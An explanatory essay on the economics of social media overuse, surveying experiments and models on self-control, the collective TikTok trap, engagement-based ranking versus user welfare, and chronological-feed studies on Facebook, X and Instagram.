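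Another randomly assigned group could set daily limits for each app, which took effect the next day and usually couldn't be overridden on the spot. Although nobody paid them to do so, 78 per cent set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the limit tool for three weeks, which someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to do.

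From these results, the researchers estimate that people would use the apps 48 minutes a day less, or 31 per cent, if they had no self-control problems. The estimate is higher than 22 minutes because of habit, as using the apps more today makes using them tomorrow more appealing. It depends on a model with several simplifying assumptions, and the data come from the early months of the pandemic. Taken at face value, it implies that about 37 minutes of a two-hour session are excess and that an average user would have chosen the other 83 minutes beforehand.

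*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, estimates the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across all American users. It compares this with estimates that individual platforms create between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of consumer surplus a year in the United States. A person can overuse something and still be glad to have it, as many people do with chocolate. However, these surplus estimates hold everyone else's use fixed, which is what the student in the third case would object to.

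### The collective trap

Bursztyn and colleagues recruited American college students and asked those who used TikTok or Instagram to value three four-week arrangements. In the first, the student alone would leave the app. In the second, the student would decide whether to leave after the researchers had asked all the other participating students at the same university to leave. In the third, all the participating students, including the one answering, would leave at the same time. The researchers said they would carry out one of the two campus-wide arrangements if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at the university.

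| Average valuation over four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted to leave after others have been asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

TikTok is worth $55 a month to its average user by the usual measure. But the same users would pay an average of $24 to have the app taken away from everyone, including themselves. About 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users placed a negative value on the app's existence.

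The two valuations have different baselines:

value of using = U(on the app, others on it) − U(off the app, others on it) = $55

value of the app existing = U(on the app, others on it) − U(nobody on it) = −$24

Subtracting the first line from the second gives −$79, the value of being off TikTok while others are on it, compared with a world in which nobody uses it. A student in this position uses TikTok to avoid most of a loss that its popularity has created. Among users who wished the platform didn't exist, 76 per cent of those on Instagram and 40 per cent of those on TikTok said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out.

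The second row of the table shows why students can't easily quit by agreement. Even when the other students had been asked to leave, the average TikTok user still wanted $39 to follow them. On average, users would pay to leave only if one decision removed everybody, so Sunstein isn't quite right to describe the valuations as flipping once others leave too. If a hall of residence agreed informally to quit, each resident would be tempted to stay on. This has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, where each person's best choice leads to a result that everyone involved likes less.

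A general dislike of phones or technology companies might have produced the same negative numbers, so the researchers repeated the exercise with map apps, which kept a large positive value even when everyone would lose them. *Product market traps in social media*, a later brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), reports that 83 per cent of the students who did not use TikTok would also pay to have it switched off on campus.

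The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The final samples were modest, with 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. Only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to share their usernames to take part, and those who refused seem to like the apps more. Among Instagram users who refused, 39 per cent preferred a world without Instagram, against 57 per cent of those who agreed. Although 60 per cent of TikTok users put a negative monetary value on its existence for the month, only 33 per cent said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Perhaps many students would like everyone to take a break from TikTok but wouldn't want to lose it permanently.

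### Wanting money to feel better

The experiments seem contradictory because Facebook users want about $100 to leave for a month, yet people who leave feel slightly better. Spending time away does little to resolve this. According to Sunstein, people who had just spent a month away in the 2020 experiment still wanted a median of about $86 to stay away for another. The comparison with $100 is rough, since only people who had asked for less than $102 could be paid to leave.

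That restriction explains a little of the contradiction, because the people who value Facebook most are missing from the well-being results. The small size of the improvement probably explains more. A shift of 0.09 standard deviations is detectable in an average over many people, but one person could easily miss it among a month's ordinary ups and downs, or attribute it to something else. Sunstein adds that people may have started from their first figure and adjusted it only slightly.

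Users may also be reasonably accepting a little more anxiety in return for news of a cousin's baby or knowledge of an election, since mood is only one of the things they care about. Everyone in these experiments was also leaving a platform that their friends still used. The payment they ask for may therefore include compensation for being left out, which would shrink if their friends left too.

Whether leaving makes people better off depends on how welfare is defined. If it means getting what they choose, the $100 is enough to conclude that leaving makes them worse off, and their better mood shows at most that they hadn't foreseen every effect. If it means reported well-being, leaving helps them slightly, and the $86 shows how bad people are at noticing what affects their mood.

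If welfare is what people prefer on reflection, the $86 deserves more weight than the $100, because the people who gave that figure had tried going without Facebook and were choosing for a month ahead. It suggests that most of them do want to keep Facebook. This fits with the evidence of self-control problems, since someone can want both to keep an app and to use it a third less. Stated preferences count for or against Facebook depending on whether people are asked about having the app, the time they spend on it or whether it should exist. If welfare means having one's needs met, the lost political knowledge counts against leaving and any extra sleep counts in favour, whether or not the user cares about either.

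A company that chose consumer surplus as the proxy for its feed to maximise might try to make the feed harder to give up, and it could do so by making life worse for people who leave. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that companies have this incentive, and suggest the green bubbles that mark messages from non-iPhone users as an example.

### Who decides what people want on reflection

Defining welfare as what people would prefer on reflection handles users who regret their scrolling better than defining it as satisfied choices, but it makes paternalism easier to justify. If people's actual choices don't settle what is good for them, someone else can claim to know better. For example, a regulator who dislikes short videos can always say that viewers would dislike them too if they thought harder about it.

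Choices made in advance are not always wiser, either. Someone planning the week on Sunday may allow ten minutes a day for videos and forget how tired they will be by Thursday. Sunstein accepts that some wasted time is a good way to relax. In the limit experiment, the surveys guided people to set limits that matched the ideal screen time they had just reported, and some may have given the answer that sounded respectable.

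One reply is to rely on what people do to restrain themselves. Participants in that experiment chose their own limits, and many would pay to keep them, so the evidence that they wanted to use their phones less came from their own choices rather than a researcher's opinion of how they should live. This approach works less well for people who don't realise they have a problem. Participants without limits or payments repeatedly underestimated how much they would use the apps, though only by about 4 per cent.

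What is good for someone is a separate question from what others may do about it. One can think the scroller is worse off and still deny that anyone has the right to lock his phone. Allcott and colleagues recommend measures that help people follow their own long-run preferences while leaving them as much choice as possible. The need for help varies widely. They estimate that self-control problems add less than ten minutes of use a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent, so a single compulsory limit would restrict many people who have little to gain from it.

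A feed also has to put something first. Ranking by engagement already favours whatever users find hardest to resist, so ranking by what they asked for at a calmer moment seems no more intrusive. The argument is weaker for bans, because users can still search for content that is ranked low but cannot get around a ban.

Even a student with strong willpower and accurate beliefs could be caught in the collective trap. Switching an app off for a whole campus wouldn't be paternalistic towards such students, because they want this and can't arrange it alone. But about 40 per cent of the TikTok users in the experiment did not put a negative value on TikTok's existence, and a shutdown would take it from them for other people's benefit.

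## Why engagement can rise while users become worse off

A platform that sees only the regretful scroller's behaviour will probably take his long sessions as a sign that he likes the feed, and give him more of the same. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest finish it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

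In one model, the platform wants only to maximise users' welfare but can observe only what they do. Engagement can still rise while welfare falls, so the problem can arise without greed.

### Two systems and one feed

In the model, a user goes through a feed one item at a time, and two decision processes control when the user stops. *System 1* is impulsive and responds only to the current item. *System 2* looks ahead and considers the whole visit, and the model treats its preferences as what the user really wants.

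| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v | Average value of an item while system 2 still wants more | 1.5 |
| W | Value of spending the same time on something else | 1 |
| q | *Span*, the probability after each item that system 2 still wants more | 0.9 |
| p | *Moreishness*, the probability that an item makes the user take the next one on impulse | Varies |

With a span of q = 0.9, system 2 has a one-in-ten chance of being finished after each item. The part of the visit that the user wants therefore lasts 1/(1 − q) = 10 items on average. Each item is worth 1.5 but uses time worth 1, so these ten items add 5 to the user's welfare.

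Once system 2 has had enough, the user can leave only if the last item didn't trigger system 1. If it did, the user takes another item, which may trigger system 1 again. This produces p/(1 − p) extra items on average. They are worth nothing to system 2, and each still uses time worth W. Adding the two parts of the visit gives

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

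System 2 also decides whether to open the app, taking the extra items into account. If the welfare formula gives a negative number, the user stays away, and both welfare and session length are zero.

Suppose the platform can change only the moreishness of its content.

| Moreishness (p) | Session length | Welfare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
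| Above 5/6 | 0 | 0 |

A company that ran A/B tests on session length would count every increase in moreishness up to 5/6 as an improvement. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, sessions are longest exactly where user welfare reaches zero. While welfare is positive, the user keeps visiting, and slightly more moreish content lengthens the visits. Once welfare falls below zero, the user quits at once, or goes "cold turkey". This would baffle the company, because its metric had improved steadily until then.

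### Better content or more moreish content

Longer sessions can also be good for users. Starting again from p = 0, suppose the platform finds material that holds people's real interest for longer, raising the span from 0.9 to about 0.93. Sessions grow from 10 items to 14, and welfare grows from 5 to 7. Raising moreishness to 0.8 instead also produces 14-item sessions, but it cuts welfare to 1. Average session length is the same in both cases, so you can't tell from it which change the platform made.

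Platforms can't set p, q and v directly. They choose features they can observe, such as a video's topic or length, and each choice results in some combination of the three. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations a platform can reach its *content manifold*. Some manifolds are like salad, where the items people consume most are usually good for them, and others are like crisps, where they often aren't. In the poster version of the paper, Kleinberg and colleagues note that the most-watched calculus tutorial may simply be the best one, whereas clickbait can get many views but have little value.

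Many changes probably raise value and moreishness together, as when a platform finds funnier videos. Suppose value v increases with moreishness p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. Welfare rises from 5 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 0.5, then falls to zero near p = 0.9, where sessions reach their maximum of about 18.6 items. As in the two-hour example of videos and friends' news, an early check would make the metric look safe because welfare would still be rising.

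Engagement can also mislead when users have perfect self-control. Someone who wants to fix a tap might choose either a clear video (v = 3, q = 0.5) or a padded series (v = 1.2, q = 0.9), neither of which is moreish. The clear video leads to sessions of 2 items and welfare of 4, while the series leads to sessions of 10 items and welfare of 2, because it takes longer to give the user what they came for. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is worse for users than the best available, it either is more moreish or has both a longer span and a lower value per item.

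They also show when engagement is a good proxy. If moreishness never exceeds *a*, and the average value of the content always stays within *b* of some level v₀, then maximising engagement costs the user at most

2*b* × (session length with the best content) + *a*(v₀ + *b*)/(1 − *a*)

If both limits are 0.05, v₀ is 1.5 and the best session has 10 items, the loss is at most 1.08, while total welfare is about 5. Nearly all of this maximum loss comes from the differences in value, which accumulate over the session.

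A platform can learn what kind of content it has by asking users how long they had wanted to stay. The gap between that and their actual session length is p/(1 − p), so it measures moreishness but not welfare. The phone experiment in the previous section estimated that 31 per cent of use was excess, which in this model means about 4.5 unwanted items on top of 10 wanted ones. With the same excess, welfare is 0.5 if v is 1.5 and 15.5 if v is 3. Minimising regretted use would also be a poor objective, because regretted use is zero when people never open the app.

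Satisfaction surveys are also easy to misread. Kleinberg and colleagues calculate that at p = 0.8, average welfare is −0.3 for sessions of 10 items, 1.1 for 20 and 8.5 for 40, because very long sessions are mostly ones in which the user had a lot they wanted to see. Users surveyed after the longest sessions would therefore report the most satisfaction, even though raising p from 0 to 0.8 cut average welfare from 5 to 1. Comparing satisfaction between two versions of the feed avoids this mistake. Other researchers infer reflective preferences from whether people come back.

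Inserting breaks is another way to test for moreish content. If many users leave straight after a break, that suggests they were stuck in the feed, since users who still want more will carry on. The model treats a break as an item that has no value or moreishness and never satisfies the user's interest. If one item in ten is a break on average, and a break takes as long as any other item, welfare at p = 5/6 rises from 0 to 0.9. At p = 0, the same breaks lower welfare from 5 to 3.9, because they waste the time of users who want to be there.

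The layout of an app also affects moreishness. Autoplay removes a moment when system 2 might have stopped. A page of thumbnails makes the user choose, but any of them can trigger an impulsive click. If each independently has a 20 per cent chance of doing so, ten thumbnails will trigger at least one impulsive click 89 per cent of the time. More thumbnails also give system 2 better options. Kleinberg and colleagues find that maximising engagement tends to produce more options than is best for users, though they also construct a case where it produces too few.

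### Why worthy recommendations can fail

Recommending only the most worthwhile content often fails as a remedy for content that is hard to stop consuming. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) explains why. One author ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix's old DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later. The author finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

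Their model concerns which item people pick, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues model how long people stay. Every option has some *enrichment*, the value the user gets from it, and some *temptation*, its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

A lower λ gives temptation more weight. The user can also choose an *outside option*, which is whatever they could do away from the platform. The following numbers, with λ = 0.25, illustrate two of the paper's examples.

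| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious documentary | 8 | 1 | 2.75 |
| Popular science video | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cat video | 1 | 8 | 6.25 |
| Online gambling (outside option) | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Studying for an exam (outside option) | 9 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose the user's outside option is gambling. If the platform recommends the documentary, the user gambles and gets no enrichment. If it recommends the popular science video, the user watches it and gets an enrichment of 5. If it adds the cat video to the list, the user watches the cat video instead and gets 1. An extra recommendation can't harm people who always choose what is best for them, because they can ignore it.

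For a student who should be revising, the popular science video is the wrong recommendation, because it replaces 9 units of enrichment with 5. The platform does better to recommend the documentary, which the student will ignore, or nothing at all. But it often won't know whether a user would otherwise be studying or gambling. If the two are equally likely, recommending the documentary leads to 4.5 units on average, compared with 5 for the popular science video. Anwar and colleagues prove that if a platform knows everything except which outside option is currently available, it can recommend whatever leads to the most enrichment on average in each round, without planning ahead.

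They simulated 1,000 users and found that this rule beat recommenders based on clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. When the platform's content was more enriching than the outside options, the recommenders based on clicks or temptation beat the one based on enrichment alone, because they kept people away from those worse options. These results give limited support to the model, since the simulated users behave as it assumes. Another test used real film ratings, but the researchers had to simulate the clicks and assumed that temptation did not affect the ratings.

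The model suits YouTube and Netflix better than X, where people see nearly every post the feed shows them. It also requires information that server logs don't contain, such as whether a user who closes the app goes to bed or opens a gambling site. Anwar and colleagues suggest brief surveys about how people spend their time elsewhere.

### The cost of training a feed

Users can try to fix the feed themselves by refusing content they don't want more of. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out how far ahead a user must look for this to be worthwhile.

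In this model, system 2 decides whether to start an item, and system 1 determines how long the user stays with it. The algorithm maximises time spent and infers each user's interests from what they accept and refuse. For example, a listener wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. At work, the listener values a calm song at 10 and a song by the singer at 8, but the singer's songs keep everyone listening longer. If enough other people prefer the singer, the algorithm will recommend the singer by default.

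Accepting the singer gives the listener 8 every time. In the simplest case, one refusal gives nothing now and 10 every time afterwards. The refusal therefore costs 8 and gains 2 on each later occasion, so it pays off only for a listener who looks more than five interactions ahead, counting the current one. In general,

critical horizon = r(b)/(r(b) − r(a))

where r(a) is the reward from the tempting content and r(b) is the reward from the better content. If the singer's songs were worth 9, the critical horizon would be ten interactions. Users with shorter horizons accept the tempting content every time, and their losses keep growing for as long as they use the service.

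This is easier when users can object with little effort. Suppose calm songs hold the listener half as long as the singer's, and pressing a "not for me" button reduces the listener's utility by 0.5. The critical horizon then falls from 5 interactions to 3.25, because the listener can keep playing some of the singer's songs while still signaling that calm music is better. X's "not interested" option provides this kind of signal.

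Shirali assumes that users know how much each kind of content is worth to them and that the algorithm already accounts for their strategies. Real users have to guess how their behavior will change the feed, so the burden on them is probably heavier than the formula implies.

### Misreading users or exploiting them

A rival explanation is that platforms may knowingly make their products worse to keep people on them longer, because advertising revenue rises with time spent. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models this choice. In the model, a more addictive platform is less worth joining, but those who join want to spend more time on it.

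Suppose a user splits two hours between two apps, and the benefit from each depends on hours spent minus addictiveness. The user divides the time so that this difference is the same for both apps. If neither is addictive, the user spends an hour on each and gets a full hour's benefit from it. If one app raises its addictiveness to 0.5, it gets 1.25 hours and the other gets 0.75. If the other app then does the same, the user goes back to spending an hour on each, but gets only half an hour's benefit from it.

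Competition can therefore make apps worse when people have little attention to spare, but it helps when they have plenty, because a user who has other apps can more easily refuse to join a bad one. In this model, a platform that earns only a fixed price, regardless of use, has no reason to be addictive. Even so, Ichihashi and Kim find that users can be better off with platforms that compete for attention, because those platforms may have to offer more to persuade people to join.

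Users' behaviour alone can't show which explanation is right. In the first worked example, a kind company that mistakes long sessions for happiness and a cynical one that sells advertisements by the minute would both choose p = 5/6. If they learned that welfare had fallen to zero, the kind company would cut moreishness to zero and accept sessions a third shorter, while the cynical one would change nothing. The best evidence is therefore what a company does after credible research shows that a popular feature harms users, particularly if fixing it would reduce viewing time.

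Comparing business models would also help identify the cause. If it is advertising revenue, subscription services and charities should have less of the problem. If it is misreading engagement, any service that ranks by engagement should have it. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that even a browser plug-in designed purely to help users would have to rank by engagement if it had no other data. The comparison is imperfect because subscription services may also profit from engagement, since subscribers who watch more may be less likely to cancel. Anwar and colleagues cite Reed Hastings, who as head of Netflix in 2017 counted sleep among its competitors, years before the company sold advertising.

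Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* describes internal Meta research, revealed in court cases, in which teenagers said they wanted to spend less time on Instagram but couldn't stop. The researchers called this "an addict's narrative". Meta therefore had good reason to doubt that long sessions meant satisfied users. Other internal documents discussed attracting children before their teens, which suggests a commercial motive but doesn't establish what Meta believed about their welfare.

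In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent over features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and awarded a young woman $6 million. *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that half of the award was punitive damages. California allows these only for malice, oppression or fraud, so the jury evidently saw more than an honest misreading of users, which could have been enough for negligence. Meta has appealed, and says that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

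In a separate trial, lawyers for more than two dozen states told jurors that Meta had hidden what it knew and put profits ahead of safety, while Meta called its safety practices best in class, according to Law360's *'Profits Won'*. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that Meta settled with nearly every state in August for up to $18 billion and agreed to change Instagram and Facebook. The settlement doesn't establish that the states' claims were true.

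Misreading may well explain why companies adopted engagement as an objective, but it is a weaker explanation for why they kept it after research like Meta's. The published documents don't establish why companies in general kept it, since they mostly concern teenagers and one company. Kleinberg and colleagues add that even people who mainly blame profit need a model of users, because regulators have to decide which practices to restrict.

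### When the assumptions fail

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that system 2 represents the user's true preferences. Their formula gives no value to items that people watch on impulse, which seems too strict, since a silly video at the end of a long day can be fun. If each of these items is worth 0.6, then at p = 5/6 the five extra items reduce the user's welfare by 2 instead of 5, and welfare is 3. If each is worth 1 or more, longer sessions do no harm in the example.

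Anwar and colleagues suggest letting users choose at the start between an engagement-based recommender and one that maximises enrichment. They expect users to choose the second because they would be deciding reflectively. That choice would be useful evidence of what people want when they are calm. But someone asked halfway through a funny video might choose differently, and the initial choice can't show which preference should take priority.

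Another assumption of the model is that users know roughly what a visit will be worth. If they don't, welfare can fall below zero. Someone who thinks p is 0.5 when it is 0.9 expects welfare of 4 from a visit but gets −4. Most errors are probably smaller, since participants in the phone experiment underestimated their use by only about 4 per cent on average. If a user expects a session of 15 items and it lasts 4 per cent longer, welfare at the engagement maximum is −0.6 instead of zero. Users also start some visits without much of a decision, such as when a friend sends them a link to a video.

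Habits could leave users even worse off. In the model, using an app today doesn't make it more tempting tomorrow, but the phone experiment found that it does. People might join an app when visits are good for them and find it harder to leave as the visits get worse.

The threat of quitting protects some users more than others. Suppose a second user of the same feed has a better alternative, with W = 1.2, and stops visiting once p passes 5/7. At p = 5/7, both users have sessions of 12.5 items, and the first still has welfare of 2.5. A platform that maximises total viewing time will not raise p further, because losing the second user would cut the total from 25 items to 15 at most. But a platform that maximises the average session among people who still visit will raise p to 5/6, because the average rises from 12.5 to 15. Including users who leave in the average, with sessions of zero, is a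 simple safeguard, though it still allows the platform to push the second user's welfare to zero.

A rival app's tactics can also affect users who don't leave their current app. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) considers a rival to Instagram that switches to extremely addictive content, which makes sessions longer but reduces their number. Instagram may respond by showing fewer advertisements to win back attention, even though the rival has become worse at attracting people.

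The collective trap also lowers W, which weakens the threat of quitting. If W falls from 1 to 0.8 in the first example, the user will tolerate sessions of up to 18.75 items before quitting, instead of 15.

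## What experiments show about ranked feeds and personalised recommendations

In the models of the previous section, engagement can rise while users become worse off. Researchers can test whether this happens on real platforms by giving people two versions of a feed and comparing their engagement and some measure of their welfare. Most of these experiments compare a ranked feed with a chronological one.

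### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one over two weeks in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each user, and covered the page so that the user couldn't see them yet. The researchers also retrieved the ten newest tweets from the accounts the user followed.

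Participants then rated all the tweets, about twenty each, in random order. For each tweet, they reported what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see similar tweets on Twitter. For political tweets, they also rated slant and hostility, and said how they felt about each political side after reading the tweet. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations, and a positive number means the ranked feed had more of the quality.

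| What participants rated | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
| --- | --- |
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Author's hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
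| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If ratings followed a normal distribution, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68 per cent of chronological ones. Users wanted the ranked tweets very slightly more overall, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the newest political tweets from accounts they followed. Ranking still raised the company's metric, time spent on the platform, according to internal Twitter A/B tests that Milli and colleagues cite.

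Users' choices of whom to follow can't explain the whole difference in anger between the ranked and chronological feeds, because tweets from the angry people they follow appear in both. Users' ratings of the political tweets also suggest that they don't prefer the angriest tweets from the people they follow.

Readers of the ranked feed felt more of every emotion in the survey, including both happiness and anger. The researchers had expected them to feel happier but less angry, because they thought a company that tests whether users return would end up favouring pleasant posts. Strong feelings of any kind may be enough to keep people on the app.

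Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating tweets one at a time is very different from scrolling through a feed. But the results were similar when the researchers had GPT-4 label the same tweets for anger, slant and hostility, so the participants' judgements weren't especially unusual.

Milli and colleagues also used the ratings to build a third feed for each user, ranked by stated preference. A tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the feed, with ties broken at random. Users' preference for this feed is not evidence that it was better, because the researchers used those same preferences to build it. But the feed was also happier, less angry and less partisan than the one Twitter had chosen, which the scoring method did not guarantee.

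However, much of the improvement came from showing readers fewer tweets by their political opponents, which accounted for almost all of the fall in partisanship. For example, a Democrat might say they don't want to see a Republican's attack on Democrats but do want to see a Democrat's attack on Republicans. The stated-preference feed would drop the first tweet and keep the second, so it would contain less hostility in total but just as much towards Republicans. The results roughly fit this pattern, and readers' feelings about the two sides were no better than with Twitter's own ranking.

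When several tweets had the same score, the researchers chose those without hostility instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing readers more from their own side. It probably worked so well because a three-point scale produces many ties. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, half of which Twitter's engagement ranking had picked. A platform with millions of posts might find civil ones from the other side that users would be glad to read.

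### Switching the algorithm off

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, worked with Meta to study how a feed affects people over several months, which a rating of one tweet can't show. From September to December 2020, during the American election, they gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed and left the others with the usual ranking. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform.

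The chronological group spent substantially less time on the platforms and was less active. Its Facebook feed contained 15.2 per cent more political content, 68.8 per cent more content from untrustworthy sources, and fewer insults and slurs. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* reports that hateful and intolerant content fell by almost half, and attributes the rise in untrustworthy content to the loss of Meta's penalty for sources that repeatedly share misinformation.

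A platform's ranking therefore does more than maximise engagement. Switching to a chronological feed stops the platform from promoting whatever gets a reaction, but it also removes the ranking's safeguards. If the chronological feed does worse on some measure, that may mean only that the safeguards were useful.

Three months on a different feed had no significant effect on political knowledge, on how far apart people were on the issues, or on *affective polarisation*, which is hostility towards the opposing party and its supporters. Guess and colleagues' results are good evidence that changing one person's feed for a few months will not change that person's politics much, but they aren't evidence about loneliness or lost sleep.

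A University of Massachusetts Amherst team led by Chhandak Bagchi has challenged part of the experiment. According to India Education Diary's *UMass Amherst-Led Team Challenges Claims About Facebook’s Algorithm and Election Misinformation*, the team points out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's news feed around the start of November 2020 to make untrustworthy election news less visible. The ranked feed therefore showed less of this news than usual for much of the experiment.

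Suppose that 5 in every 100 posts on the chronological feed came from untrustworthy sources, and that the ranked feed had 4 in normal times but 3 under the emergency measures. An experiment run under those measures would find 67 per cent more untrustworthy posts on the chronological feed, compared with 25 per cent more in normal times. Random assignment makes the two groups of people comparable, but the result still depends on November's atypical algorithm.

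The challenge also somewhat weakens the finding on attitudes, since the normal algorithm might have affected them more. It barely weakens the finding on time spent, because a campaign against untrustworthy news seems unlikely to have made Facebook much more engaging.

### Switching the algorithm on

People who switch from a ranked feed to a chronological one still follow the accounts that the ranked feed led them to follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, designed an experiment that could detect this. In the summer of 2023, without X's involvement, they randomly assigned American users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76 per cent had used the ranked feed and 24 per cent the chronological one, so the assignment switched the algorithm off for some people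 and on for others. In total, 4,965 people completed the final survey. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, each relative to people who stayed on the feed they had already been using.

| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06, not significant |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02, not significant |
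| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03, not significant | +0.01, not significant |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's views in a conservative direction on policy priorities, the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, but switching it off didn't move them back. Gauthier and colleagues examined the first 100 posts in each kind of feed and found that the ranked feed favoured entertainers and political activists and showed 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations. Conservative posts were about 20 per cent more likely to appear in the ranked feed, and liberal posts about 3 per cent more likely.

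People new to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists. Their chronological feeds then contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. This helps explain why leaving the ranked feed changed so little, both here and in the Facebook experiment. But people who had chosen a chronological feed before the study may also react differently from those who had used the ranked one. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics, though this adjustment can't account for traits such as a desire for control.

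The political tilt predates Elon Musk's ownership of Twitter. The company had long kept a control group of nearly two million daily active accounts on a chronological feed, and *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) reports that its algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied. A change in someone's politics matters here because people who opened the ranked feed for entertainment hadn't asked for it, though such a change isn't in itself a gain or a loss of welfare.

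The well-being result does not rule out harm to people who switched the algorithm on. The reported P value implies a 95 per cent range from an improvement of about 0.04 standard deviations to a worsening of about 0.10. A worsening of that size would be larger than the 0.060 gain from leaving Facebook altogether in the 2020 deactivation experiment. The group that switched the algorithm off was three times as large, so its range is narrower, and an improvement of more than about 0.03 is unlikely. For the average person already on X's ranked feed, changing to the chronological one probably does little for life satisfaction within two months.

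### Instagram's figures

On 10 September 2026, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, told journalists in Australia that engagement can fall by as much as 50 per cent on a chronological feed and that satisfaction scores drop sharply (Constantin 2026, *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). The Australian government was planning to require platforms to offer users a chronological feed. HuffPost Greece's *Instagram* reports that the 50 per cent figure comes from the company's experience in other markets.

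Mosseri's explanation is that a chronological feed favours whoever posts most, and that friends post less than professional creators, who post less than companies. For example, if someone follows 50 friends who each post once a week and 10 brands that each post five times a day, the friends contribute 50 posts a week and the brands 350, so seven in eight posts in a chronological feed come from brands.

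Constantin replies that Instagram taught companies to post so much by rewarding them for it, and that lower engagement is what the Australian bill's supporters want. Lower engagement doesn't prove harm, but Constantin gives too little attention to satisfaction, which is much closer to welfare. If people really like Instagram far less without ranking, that counts against chronological feeds, regardless of the effect on Meta's revenue.

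Mosseri did not say how much satisfaction fell. It would also help to know what the surveys asked, how long people had been on the new feed and whether Meta had assigned them to it at random. "As much as" 50 per cent may describe the worst market, not a typical one. Early reactions could also be misleading, because people whose feeds have been ranked for years have had little reason to unfollow brands that bore them. They might unfollow those brands after a month of seeing every post.

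The figure for engagement is believable, at least in direction, because Guess and colleagues also found a substantial fall on Meta's platforms. But engagement may not fall on feeds in general. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a change in which people see everything from accounts they retweeted the month before, and engagement rises in about a third of the months.

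Mosseri also said that only a very vocal minority wants chronological feeds back. Instagram already has one, and he estimated that a low single-digit percentage of Australian users know about it and use it. He admitted that it is hard to find, so the low figure is weak evidence about demand. According to 24 Chasa's *Шефът на Инстаграм*, he conceded that, in its ranking, Instagram over-optimises what it can measure and undervalues what is harder to measure.

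### Removing hostile posts

A platform could keep ranking its feed but show less of one kind of content. George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and three other researchers tested this on Facebook, X and YouTube. They report in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's business school, that 742 people used a browser extension for six weeks in the summer of 2022. For a randomly chosen part of the group, the extension hid any post or comment that an automatic classifier estimated at least two in ten people would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

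On Facebook, these people spent about 9 per cent less time per day, and they saw and clicked on fewer advertisements. An index of engagement across the three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations, with the largest effect on Facebook and the smallest on YouTube. Part of the fall may have come from having less to read. Participants spent some of the time on other platforms such as Reddit instead. Their own posts also became less toxic, although the extension never hid anything they had written.

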